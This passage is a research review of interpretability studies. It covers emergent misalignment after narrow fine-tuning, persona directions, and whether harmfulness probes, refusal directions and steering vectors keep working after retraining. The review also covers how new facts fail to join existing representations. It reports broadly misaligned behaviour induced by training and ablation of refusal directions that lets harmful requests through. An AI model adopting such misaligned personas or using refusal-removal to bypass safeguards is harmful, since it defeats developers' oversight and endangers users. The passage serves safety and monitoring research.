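Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule. None of their strong runs had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They could also use the pretrained model's activations on a question to predict a fine-tuned model's alignment score on that question. Where misalignment appears therefore depends partly on representations that already exist in the pretrained model.

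### Removing the direction during training

Similar directions could still be a side effect of misalignment. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues tested for a causal role with concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes a chosen direction from the activations throughout training. If v is a unit vector along that direction, each activation becomes

h − (h·v) v

If v is (1, 0), the activation (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). Changing the first coordinate can then no longer lower the loss, so training has to fit the data another way. Nadaf reports that the method reduced misalignment by an order of magnitude. But the directions came from a comparison with a model that had already become misaligned, so fine-tuning might have created them.

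Nadaf avoided this problem by extracting a subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in activations therefore came only from what the model had been told about the speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference in each of four subject areas, and the resulting subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would. The table shows what happened when he removed or added the shared subspace.

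| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Remove a random subspace of the same rank | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Remove the subspace from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Add the subspace to the original model's activations | 0.0% | 45.4% |

These results support reuse, because a subspace that existed before fine-tuning was necessary for the misalignment to form and enough to produce it. The random subspace is a weak control, though, since it probably carried a smaller share of the activations. Removing the subspace from the weight gradient made no difference, probably because training could produce the same shift in the activations through other weight changes.

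Removing the subspace also eliminated the bad advice, medical or otherwise, that the model was being trained to give. Nadaf's measure of how well the model had learned the narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. This measure uses the same alignment scores as the main result, so the two were unlikely to change independently. The intervention may have removed a feature specific to misalignment, or it may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character.

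Removing the subspace while an already misaligned model wrote its answers eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may depend on other directions. A model can learn to use other directions when training penalises the obvious one. Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a trait direction, but according to Nadaf, this failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions. In another 2026 experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised the relevant latents, but misalignment returned in the second pass through the data. The pretrained direction therefore seems to be the easiest way for training to produce the behaviour, but not the only way.

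### Does training select a character?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) combines such findings into a general account of AI assistants. To predict stories, speeches and forum arguments, a base model has to learn to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer.

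Bayes' rule gives a rough version of the argument. Suppose the model starts with a 98% probability on a careful assistant and 2% on a malicious one. The careful assistant would write insecure code for 1% of ordinary requests, and the malicious one for 50%. After one example of insecure code, the two are about equally likely, and after two, the malicious assistant has a probability of 98%. If the user asks for insecure code for a security class, both assistants are equally likely to provide it, so the example doesn't change the probabilities. This would explain both the security-course control and inoculation prompting, in which developers add an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts so that the model doesn't become broadly misaligned.

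Marks and colleagues also note that prompts and training data shift the same persona vectors, which suggests that training works somewhat like giving the model more context. Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis" in chat models that also exists in their base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional human characters. Together with the early persona vectors in OLMo-3, this is good evidence that later training builds the Assistant at least partly from pretrained directions. It doesn't establish that those directions are sufficient, and Marks and colleagues say that later training creates some new representations. They also warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

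A rival explanation is that fine-tuning changes directions that happen to serve several purposes, without any inference about character. Nadaf tested this by calculating the first training step on insecure code and on the same code presented as teaching material. Both versions increased the model's preference for misaligned answers. The insecure version increased it more, as the selection account predicts, but the difference was only about 7% of the shared increase. A first step on harmless chat data pointed even more strongly towards misaligned answers. Much of the early movement therefore has nothing to do with the author's apparent intentions.

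If the characters come from pretraining, changing the pretraining text might prevent the problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by filtering or adding descriptions of AI behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite it for finding that more descriptions of benign AI lead to better-behaved assistants. But all four models still became broadly misaligned after narrow training, including those that had behaved best beforehand. This is consistent with the selection account. In the example above, lowering the malicious assistant's initial probability from 2% to 0.2% would delay the switch by only about one training example, and these datasets contain thousands. However, the account would also fit the opposite result, so this one gives it little support.

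It is also uncertain how far selection extends to heavier training. In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, a commenter points to the AI 2027 scenario, which predicts that large amounts of reinforcement learning will distort the existing persona instead of switching to another. The narrow fine-tuning runs behind most of this evidence are brief by comparison. They also start from chat models, so earlier chat training could have contributed to a character they bring out. Nadaf considers extracting his subspace from a base model one of the most valuable remaining experiments.

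## Does a feature keep the same direction after training and in new contexts?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues' earliest persona vectors could steer a finished chat model even though they lay at a wide angle to the final ones, so a direction can change a lot and still be useful. A direction can also remain readable but lose its influence on what the model writes. Researchers therefore have to test a tool built on an old direction on the new model, as well as measure the angle, to find out whether the tool still works.

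### A large rotation in a small model

Nabi found one of the largest rotations, in Qwen3-0.6B after GRPO. Refitted probes still worked, but the direction separating mathematics problems from factual questions had an average cosine of only 0.45 with the original. The test used 200 texts of each kind. The cosine varied across the 28 layers and fell to about 0.17 near layer 15. Representation drift grew from 0.01 in the first layer to 0.51 in the last. Within the base model, directions estimated from the group averages and from a probe's weights had a cosine of about 0.85, so these two estimates differed much less than the directions in the two models did.

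This is thin evidence for a general claim. It comes from a single author, one small model and one checkpoint that someone else trained. Word frequencies alone gave 96% accuracy, against 99.75% for the probe, so the direction may track only vocabulary. Nabi also didn't measure how far unrelated directions turned, or apply the old direction to the new model.

The tuned model descends from Qwen3-0.6B, according to *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger*, but Qwen3-0.6B has already been post-trained. The documentation page *Qwen3-0.6B* lists both pretraining and post-training, and Qwen publishes the pretrained weights separately as Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Nabi describes the starting point as a "custom Qwen3-0.6B base implementation" without saying which weights it loads. The paper probably compares a post-trained model with its direct descendant, because Open Post-Training System's *Qwen3-0.6B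 RLVR-GRPO*, a model card that appears to come from an earlier project of Nabi's, lists Qwen3-0.6B as its base model. If the paper used Qwen3-0.6B-Base instead, the rotation includes the effects of Qwen's post-training and can't be attributed to GRPO alone.

The rotation is also surprisingly large for such light training. According to the model card, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 56.3% to 60.7%. When Chopra fine-tuned a small Gemma model, matched activations in a late layer kept a cosine of at least 0.96, compared with 0.49 in the last layer here. A mismatch between Nabi's custom code and the standard software could account for some of the difference. Running the same Qwen3-0.6B weights through both implementations would show whether it does.

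### Old probes on new models

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) ran the test that Nabi's study lacks. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the developer's own chat model. The 450 training prompts came from XSTest, where harmless requests also contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. He scored each probe on types of prompt it wasn't trained on.

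Each score below is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The rotation is the angle between the base model's difference in averages and the successor's.

| Base model (AUC of its probe) | Successor | Rotation | Old probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
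| | Chat | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | Chat | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| | Chat | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | Chat | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models, and the size of the rotation didn't predict how much their performance changed. Refitting them helped in all eight cases, but by at most 0.033.

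Simple geometry explains why a rotation of 30 degrees does so little harm. Suppose each class forms a round cloud, and the centres are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Reading the classes along a direction at an angle θ to the line between the centres reduces d to d cos θ. With d = 2, the AUC is 0.92. A rotation of 30 degrees lowers d to 1.73 and the AUC only to 0.89.

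On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a refitted probe finds, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Some of the rotation may have been perpendicular to the probes' weights, where it wouldn't affect their output. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory because the uncertainty for each model is large.

The same formula gives a rough estimate for Nabi's model. An accuracy of 99.75% corresponds to a separation of about 5.6 standard deviations. If the clouds were round, the old direction would still have an AUC of about 0.96 where the cosine is 0.45, but only about 0.75 where the cosine is 0.17. A monitor built on the old direction might therefore work in most layers and fail in the middle ones.

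Tsatsos also measured the rotation of 38 control directions, such as the one for whether a prompt starts with "How". Under distillation, they turned about as far as the harmfulness direction, so the rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness. He rescaled every coordinate before computing the angles, because a few coordinates with very large values can dominate a raw cosine. In one model pair, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he left out. Nabi's cosines are raw, which is another reason to treat them with caution.

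A less carefully recorded run included models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their directions had cosines of at least 0.999 with the originals, and the old probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. These checkpoints show that reinforcement learning doesn't always cause large rotations, but Tsatsos says they show nothing about reinforcement learning in general, because the models had barely changed.

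Truthfulness probes transfer well from a base model to its chat version. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to tell true statements from false ones in Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to its chat version. On six datasets, these probes' accuracy was between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than that of probes fitted to the chat model. Adding the base model's truthfulness direction also flipped the chat model's "true" and "false" answers as effectively as adding the chat model's own direction.

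### When an old direction no longer controls behaviour

Refusal gave a very different result. Du and colleagues computed separate refusal directions for Llama-3.1-8B and two models trained from it, Meta's chat model and a Tülu model with only supervised fine-tuning. They removed each direction while the model read harmful requests and added it while the model read harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of answers that opened with a refusal phrase.

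| Model | Requests | No change | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | Harmful, direction removed | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Tülu | Harmless, direction added | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Chat | Harmful, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Chat | Harmless, direction added | 0% | 100% | 8% |

In the chat model, the old direction had almost no effect, but refitting it restored full control. In the Tülu model, the old direction could cause refusals but not prevent them, and even the refitted direction prevented only a few. The Tülu model may spread refusal over several directions, in which case no single replacement would be enough.

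The old direction may also have been a poor estimate, because the base model may have had little refusal behaviour for the method to find. It refused only 21% of the harmful requests, and still refused 17% with its own direction removed.

Both this study and Tsatsos's include Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version. The base model's probe can still read harmfulness in the chat model's representations, but removing the base model's direction from the chat model leaves its refusals intact. The comparison isn't exact because the studies used different prompts and layers. Even so, developers can't infer from a successful probe transfer that steering will also transfer.

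*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering vectors for mathematical reasoning work in related models. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer while leaving the model's own weights frozen. They inserted the base model's vectors into each related model and compared the accuracy gain with that from vectors trained directly on the related model. The base model's vectors achieved 94% of that gain in the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 55% in that of Qwen2.5-7B and 74% in that of Llama-3.1-8B. In the math versions of the two Qwen models, they achieved 36% and 32%.

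Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with chat vectors keeping 28% to 38% of the gain in the base models. In one case, vectors from the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model made the chat model perform worse than it did with no vectors.

A steering vector may transfer between models partly because both do better after a particular opening word, which doesn't require a shared reasoning direction. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the last layer mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's gain.

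### Predicting steerability and detecting drift

Knowing in advance which directions will fail would be useful. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) proposes a family of scores based on the distances between texts in activation space. One version, which needs labels, measures how closely those distances match the classes. Across 35 to 69 text-embedding models and three tasks, it predicted "steerability" with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

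Raju measured steerability only as the drop in a probe's accuracy when each embedding was moved along the probe's weights. The models generated no text, so the result doesn't show that Raju's score can predict changes in behaviour. A standard measure of class separation predicted this drop nearly as well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95, although Raju's score still had predictive value after accounting for that measure.

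Raju tabulated the distances between a base model's representations of every pair of texts, did the same for its chat version, and defined drift as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two tables. Across 23 pairs of models with up to 7 billion parameters, drift averaged 25.1%, compared with 12.9% when measured with CKA. The two measures use different scales, so the larger number isn't necessarily more accurate.

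Like CKA, the drift score Raju defines for these pairs stays the same if training rotates all the activations together, so it can miss a change that would stop an old probe from working. Raju presents sensitivity to rotation as an advantage of the method, but this applies only to a different version, which compares random halves of the coordinates within one model.

### Features that are not single lines

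The angle between two lines is the wrong measure for a feature that spans a plane, such as the circle for the days of the week. Engels and colleagues described this circle in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found another for the months, and tested whether models use them. When they moved an activation to another point on the circle in Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, the model's answer to questions such as what day comes two days after Monday changed to match the new point.

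For such a feature, "the same direction" could mean that its plane has not moved. To check this, a researcher can make two perpendicular unit vectors from the old plane the columns of a matrix B, and two from the new plane the columns of B′. The singular values of BᵀB′ are the cosines of the angles between the planes. If both singular values are 1, the planes are identical.

The days could still have moved within the plane. Seven evenly spaced days are about 51 degrees apart. If training turned the circle by that amount, every day would move to its neighbour's old position, and a probe fitted before that training would classify every Monday as a Tuesday. Both cosines would still be 1, and the days would form a circle in the same order. A researcher therefore has to compare the plane, the arrangement of the points and their position around the circle.

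Some features don't correspond to a line or a plane. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat the sequence from memory (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). The smallest networks stored the item at each position using a different order of magnitude, rather than a different direction. Larger networks used linear representations.

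A feature can keep its direction after training and still be decoded incorrectly if its scale changes. Suppose a network stores the digits 3 and 7 as 3.7 along one axis. If training doubles the scale, the value becomes 7.4, and the old decoding rule gives 7 and 4. Both digits are wrong, even though the cosine between the old and new axes is 1. Checking whether this kind of code has stayed the same therefore requires comparing the scale at which each value is stored and the order in which the network reads the values. The example comes from small recurrent networks and doesn't show that large language models store much this way.

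### Movement without any training

A model's representations can also change while its weights stay fixed. In *In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park and colleagues placed ordinary words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a hidden grid. They then wrote prompts for Llama-3.1-8B by stepping from one word to a neighbouring one. When the prompt was long enough, the average activations for the words formed a similar grid, even though the layout was unrelated to the words' meanings.

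When the researchers put the days of the week in a new order, the new arrangement appeared alongside the old one, but the old one remained dominant. Pretrained structure therefore seems harder to change through the prompt when the words already have strong relations to one another.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen and colleagues studied directions that separate factual from non-factual answers. Over a conversation, a claim could move from the factual side to the non-factual side, or the reverse. The changes mostly affected claims related to the conversation, not general knowledge. Replaying a conversation written by another model had a similar effect, but a story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker one. Steering along the same direction could have very different effects at different points in the conversation.

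The feature itself may not have moved in these conversations. If the model is playing a character who believes a claim, the direction might represent what is true for that character, and it would still be working normally when the claim switches between the true and false sides. A researcher could test this by refitting the probe late in the conversation. If the new probe had the same direction, the claims would have moved along a fixed axis; otherwise, the axis itself would have turned. A lie detector that treats the direction as the model's own belief would be unreliable in both cases.

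Context also affects how a steering vector works. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3 12B, a vector's effect depended mainly on the setting where it was applied, and less on the one where it was trained. On one science benchmark, steering had almost no effect on the smaller Gemma-3 4B, whichever vector was used. So when an old vector fails in a new model, a newly trained vector may do no better in the same setting.

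These studies can't show whether training moves a direction more than context does, because they don't measure both effects for the same property, in the same layers and on the same scale. Some of their results do allow a partial comparison. The AUC of Tsatsos's base-model probes was 0.09 to 0.24 lower on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, than on XSTest. Switching to a successor model changed the AUC by at most 0.027 on XSTest and 0.053 on OR-Bench. Galichin and colleagues' dictionaries likewise lost more accuracy from the change to chat text than from the change to the chat model.

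On this evidence, ordinary differences between texts can hurt a probe's performance more than distillation or chat training does. But OR-Bench may be a harder test, because its harmless prompts are designed to sound dangerous, so a lower AUC doesn't prove that any direction changed.

### Reusing a direction after retraining

After retraining a model, a developer can run the old probe on a few hundred labelled examples, including long conversations and other contexts where the monitor will be used. If the AUC does not drop much, the old direction is still usable, whatever its angle to the new direction. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) adds the useful earlier step of checking that a probe generalises across datasets on the original model. Without that check, a failure on the retrained model could come from a weakness the probe already had.

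AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, so the alarm threshold must be checked separately. On the base models, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38% to 68%, even though their AUC had hardly changed. Moving the threshold could reduce these false alarms without retraining the probe, but the probe would then miss more harmful requests.

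If the probe's ranking has got worse, refitting the probe can help, but only if the new model represents the property in a form the probe can detect. In the distilled Llama model, the old and refitted probes both had an AUC of 0.71 on OR-Bench, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the prompt text. A better set of training examples might help more here than a refitted direction. For cases where labels are scarce, *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) proposes rebuilding a direction in a new model from its activations on a shared set of reference texts, without labelled examples from that model.

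A direction used for steering needs to be tested for its effect on behaviour, preferably by both adding and removing it, since the Tülu model responded to only one of these. The same problem arises at every step when a method uses a direction during training. According to Nabi, a 2026 method called DiRL guides the model's exploration during reinforcement learning with a reasoning direction taken from the starting model and kept fixed throughout. The fixed direction might still help, but Nabi recommends measuring it again as training proceeds.

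## Why can fine-tuning fail to fit new facts into an existing representation?

Developers often fine-tune models on facts that were missing from their pretraining data. If a model has one internal representation of a subject, a new fact stored there should be available for every kind of question about that subject. But fine-tuning can leave the old representation in place and store the new fact outside it, which fits the claim that pretrained representations persist but not the claim that later training reuses them.

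### A world made of cities

This failure is hard to study in ordinary language models because nobody knows exactly what a correct representation of their subject would look like. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, therefore trained models on a small world with known coordinates, a flat map of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 people each. The training data come from seven tasks: finding the distance between two cities, the compass direction from one to another, the angle formed by three cities, the area formed by three cities, the perimeter of a group, whether a city lies inside a group, and whether two line segments cross.

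A training example is a short string such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769". The city numbers are random and the coordinates never appear, so a model can learn a city's location only from the answers. The models were six-layer transformers with 128-dimensional activations, trained from scratch to predict the next character.

Park first trained a separate model on each task. Six of the seven learned their task, and linear probes could recover the cities' coordinates from all six. The arrangement of the cities still differed considerably between tasks. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, the angle task produced a sheet, and the compass task produced separate clusters. Linear CKA between these models was as low as 0.48, and the distance model resembled the others least. The model trained on crossing segments failed to learn its task, although that task became learnable when combined with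 any other.

The arrangements were nearly fixed after about 15% of training, while accuracy continued to improve. This is much earlier than in Pythia, where many feature directions kept changing until late in pretraining. But Park's evidence is pictures of the highest-variance directions at six checkpoints, so lower-variance features could have kept moving unnoticed.

Training on several tasks made the models' representations more alike. Models trained on two or three tasks had an average CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers, even when they had no task in common. Park takes this as partial support for one proposed mechanism behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the world map was visible in the highest-variance directions without a probe. Sharing such a map could be enough to produce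 a high CKA, even if the models differ in lower-variance directions.

### Adding Atlantis

Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, collectively called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task model on them. Each run used 100,000 examples of one task, all involving at least one Atlantis city, plus some of the original data to help the model retain its earlier skills. The new cities don't contradict anything the model has learned, and every task has a correct answer for them. If the model stored their positions on its existing map, it should be able to use them in all seven tasks after training on one.

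To compare tasks with different units, Park scored the improvement on Atlantis questions. For tasks with numerical answers, the score is

log(error before / error after) / log(error before / error on ordinary cities)

A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the model handles Atlantis as well as other cities. If the error for Atlantis starts at 1,000 and the error for other cities is 10, reducing the Atlantis error to 100 scores 0.5.

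Training on angles improved the model's answers about the new Atlantis cities in all the other tasks, but after training on distances, the model could use those cities only for distances. In general, one task helped another more if separate models trained on the two tasks had similar representations. This is puzzling because the fine-tuned model had learned all the tasks together and seemed to use one map for all of them.

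The distance data contained enough information to place the cities. Distances to three known cities that don't lie on a line fix a point on a flat map, and each Atlantis city appeared in at least 1,000 examples on average. The model evidently learned something about their positions, since it could answer distance questions about them, but that information wasn't available for the other tasks.

Park next fine-tuned on all 21 pairs of tasks. If tasks don't interfere, a pair should do at least as well as its better member. For example, if training on angles alone scores 0.8 on compass questions and training on distances alone scores 0.1, training on both should score about 0.8. Every pair that scored clearly below its better member included distance, so adding correct distance data made the results worse than leaving it out.

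The activations differed in the same way. Park fitted a probe to the coordinates of 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to Atlantis. Its errors there were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distances. The probe still worked on ordinary cities it hadn't seen, so the original map had survived. A model with about four times as many parameters also generalised worse when its data included distances, which suggests that the problem isn't simply a lack of capacity.

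A model pretrained on data that included the Atlantis cities placed them as accurately as any others, so their location in the middle of the ocean isn't the problem. Park attributes the failure to the dynamics of fine-tuning, but the pretrained model was also trained on Atlantis in all seven tasks, while each fine-tuned model was trained on it in one or two. Fine-tuning on all seven tasks at once would help separate the effect of the training stage from that of the number of tasks.

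### Shared in use but not in learning

Park's explanation is that tasks can share a representation when a model computes its answers (the forward pass) without sharing it when gradients change the model's weights (the backward pass). The gradient for a task points towards the change that most quickly improves the answers to that task, and this change need not go through the representation that the other tasks use.

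A simplified model with two numbers per city shows how this can happen. The first number, m, is the city's position on a shared map, and the second, s, is zero for every old city. One task returns m and another returns m + 3s, so both return m for the old cities. A new city has a true position of 1 and starts at (m, s) = (0, 0). Training on the first task moves it to (1, 0), which also makes the second task correct. Training on the second task instead changes m and s in proportion to their influence on the answer, which is 1 to 3, so the city ends at (0.1, 0.3). The second task then correctly returns 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, but the first returns 0.1.

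In this example, the second number never varies among the old cities, so a probe fitted to them would find a perfectly orderly map with no sign of a problem. Park suggests that the distance task stores Atlantis in "hidden spaces" of this kind. The example doesn't explain why adding distances to another task's data was harmful, since training on both of the example's tasks would move Atlantis to (1, 0).

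Park hasn't identified the mechanism in the trained models either. Park tested the effect of the distance data by adding or removing them, which is good evidence that these data caused the poor results. The link between poor results and dissimilar representations is only a correlation, and Park doesn't claim that making the representations more similar would help. The correlation also depends heavily on distance, the only task that Park classes as divergent. The models are tiny by the standards of language models, and fine-tuning results were sensitive to the settings. For example, a larger batch size noticeably reduced performance on both the old and the new cities.

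### Two networks that draw the same skull

Park mentions that fine-tuning may also fail because the model's representation was never properly unified. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that this is common. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that networks trained towards a fixed objective tend to represent a single concept in several disconnected pieces (fracture) and to mix up things that should be independent (entanglement). Ideally, a network would have a unified factored representation, representing each regularity once, reusing it wherever it applies and keeping it separate from the others.

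Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from networks that each draw one image by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. On a website called Picbreeder, visitors bred such networks by repeatedly choosing the images they liked, and one lineage produced a picture of a skull. The researchers took the structure of that network, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two images look identical.

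The only input is a position in the image, so the researchers could plot every neuron's output across the whole image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and both sides of the skull depend on the same neurons. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetrical only at the output. When the researchers varied single weights in the Picbreeder network, some changes opened the mouth or closed an eye while the rest of the skull stayed intact, whereas changing a weight in the trained network distorted the picture.

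Fine-tuning also changes weights, so if both sides of the skull depend on the same weights, training that corrects one side will tend to correct the other. Otherwise, the network has to learn the correction twice. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem as a gap between observation and intervention, where two representations can be equivalent on the observed data but respond differently to an intervention.

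Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the trained network when they looked at principal components and when they changed the weights in random directions. They were checking whether the network might look tidy in a different basis, since individual neurons needn't be the right axes. It is less clear whether the result applies to networks trained on varied data. As the researchers acknowledge, a network that learned to draw thousands of skulls might discover that they are all symmetrical. Gradient descent may not be the main cause of the disorder, because in earlier work, networks evolved towards a Picbreeder image as a fixed target were also more bloated than the originals. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) attributes the problem partly to how few of the representations that solve a given task are unified and factored.

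The evidence from language models is weaker. In three trials of each problem, GPT-3 always added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but always got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different procedures for the two. But a single adding circuit could also produce these results if earlier layers extracted the numbers less reliably from sentences about animals. GPT-4 did not make the mistake, which could mean that it had unified the procedures or just that it had learned more cases.

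Their examples from interpretability research are stronger because they concern the model's computation. One analysis found that a model trained on Othello games tracked the board using many narrow rules, each for a particular arrangement of pieces. Linear probes can read the whole board from such a model, so a model can produce an orderly representation through a fractured procedure.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accepts that a typical network doesn't work from a small stock of reusable principles, but notes that some networks do find simple structures that apply across their whole domain. If so, researchers would have to measure how fractured each network's representation is. To try to prevent fractured representations during training, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an additional loss that rewards regular activation patterns like those in Picbreeder networks.

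The trained skull network is visibly disorganised, whereas Park's seven-task model has a clear map of the world but still fails to add new cities to it. Checking the activations for disorder would therefore miss the problem Park found.

### Edits that distort the map

Knowledge editing tries to change a single fact by calculating a small, targeted change to the weights instead of using ordinary training. The new fact can damage the old representation. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this in a two-layer transformer trained on facts about 2,048 made-up entities. The entities were arranged in three different circular orders, and each fact named an entity's neighbour up to four places away in either direction. After training, the model's activations formed rings in the same orders, and the model could combine relations in ways it hadn't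 seen.

The researchers then used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a wrong neighbour. They measured the effect on the representation as

R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

where D and D′ are tables of the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit. The table below shows what happened to facts about a circular order that the edit was supposed to leave alone. Average accuracy on direct questions across the three orders was about 97% before editing.

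| Places between the old and new answers | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Distortion R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.3 |

Moving an answer by one place on the ring did little harm, but moving it by two ruined most of the model's knowledge. Nishi and colleagues call this distortion "representation shattering". They argue that unrelated facts share parts of the activation space, so an edit that moves one entity to a distant point on the ring also moves many others.

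A false neighbour contradicts other facts the model has learned, so some damage might be unavoidable. But edits that corrected the model's own mistakes also lowered accuracy, by about 22 points on average. Across these edits, models with more distortion had lower accuracy, and distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy.

R is an imperfect measure of shape. If an edit doubled every activation, R would be 1 even though the ring kept its shape, and any value above 2 means that the distances have grown overall. The high values in the table therefore reflect expansion as well as rearrangement, which is visible in the researchers' pictures of rings losing their order.

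They also edited Llama 3 8B Instruct, which represents the months on a circle. They changed its answers to 36 questions, such as which month comes eight months after January, so that each was one, two or three months too early. The larger the shift, the more the circle broke up and the worse the model did on a general reasoning benchmark. The effect therefore also occurs outside toy models, though 36 mutually related false facts are a severe test of an editing method.

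Nishi and colleagues' edits damaged the shared representation by forcing a fact into it. Park's fine-tuning on distances failed in almost the opposite way, leaving the shared map usable but putting the new cities elsewhere. The map may have stayed usable because Park used ordinary training with a low learning rate and mixed in some of the old data.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

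A model can also take in a new fact from its prompt, without changing its weights. If the difficulty lies in how gradients store facts, the same model should make better use of a fact in its prompt than of one it learned by fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave the model the same invented facts through fine-tuning and in the prompt, though they sometimes put only a sample of the largest datasets in the prompt.

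In one test, models were trained on sentences that gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, such as "the director of" some film, then given the description and asked for the name. Earlier research had found that fine-tuned models fail at this, a problem known as the reversal curse. Gemini was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning.

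A simple explanation is that the usual training loss on a sentence that starts with the name teaches the model to make the description more likely after the name, but doesn't require it to make the name more likely after the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can attend to both parts and use whatever it learned in pretraining about how such statements work.

However, the near-zero score exaggerates the failure to make the inference, because it also reflects a strong bias towards certain answers. Each question had four possible names, so guessing would score about 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it always chose names that had come at the end of training sentences, which were wrong answers here.

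Fine-tuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories based on real animals and objects, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. After fine-tuning on 2,200 short documents about the hierarchy, the model did somewhat better than chance on reversed relations. Other facts may have helped it answer without reversing anything. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can associate eagles with birds. Putting the facts in the prompt still worked better overall, but it barely helped with categories that had only one fact in the data.

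The advantage of prompts also depends on the model and the material. On some tests, including drawing a conclusion from two premises, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the information in its prompt than after fine-tuning on it. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words considerably reduced the larger model's accuracy with prompts.

Lampinen and colleagues propose using prompting to improve the training data. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and to infer what followed from combining a document with the rest of the dataset, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. This brought fine-tuning close to the performance of putting the facts in the prompt on the celebrity data, and often above it on the hierarchy data. It also helped the smaller model. When the data included these inferences, training on each sentence separately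 worked better. The researchers suggest that if the preceding text states the same fact in other words, the model can already predict the next sentence and learns little from it.

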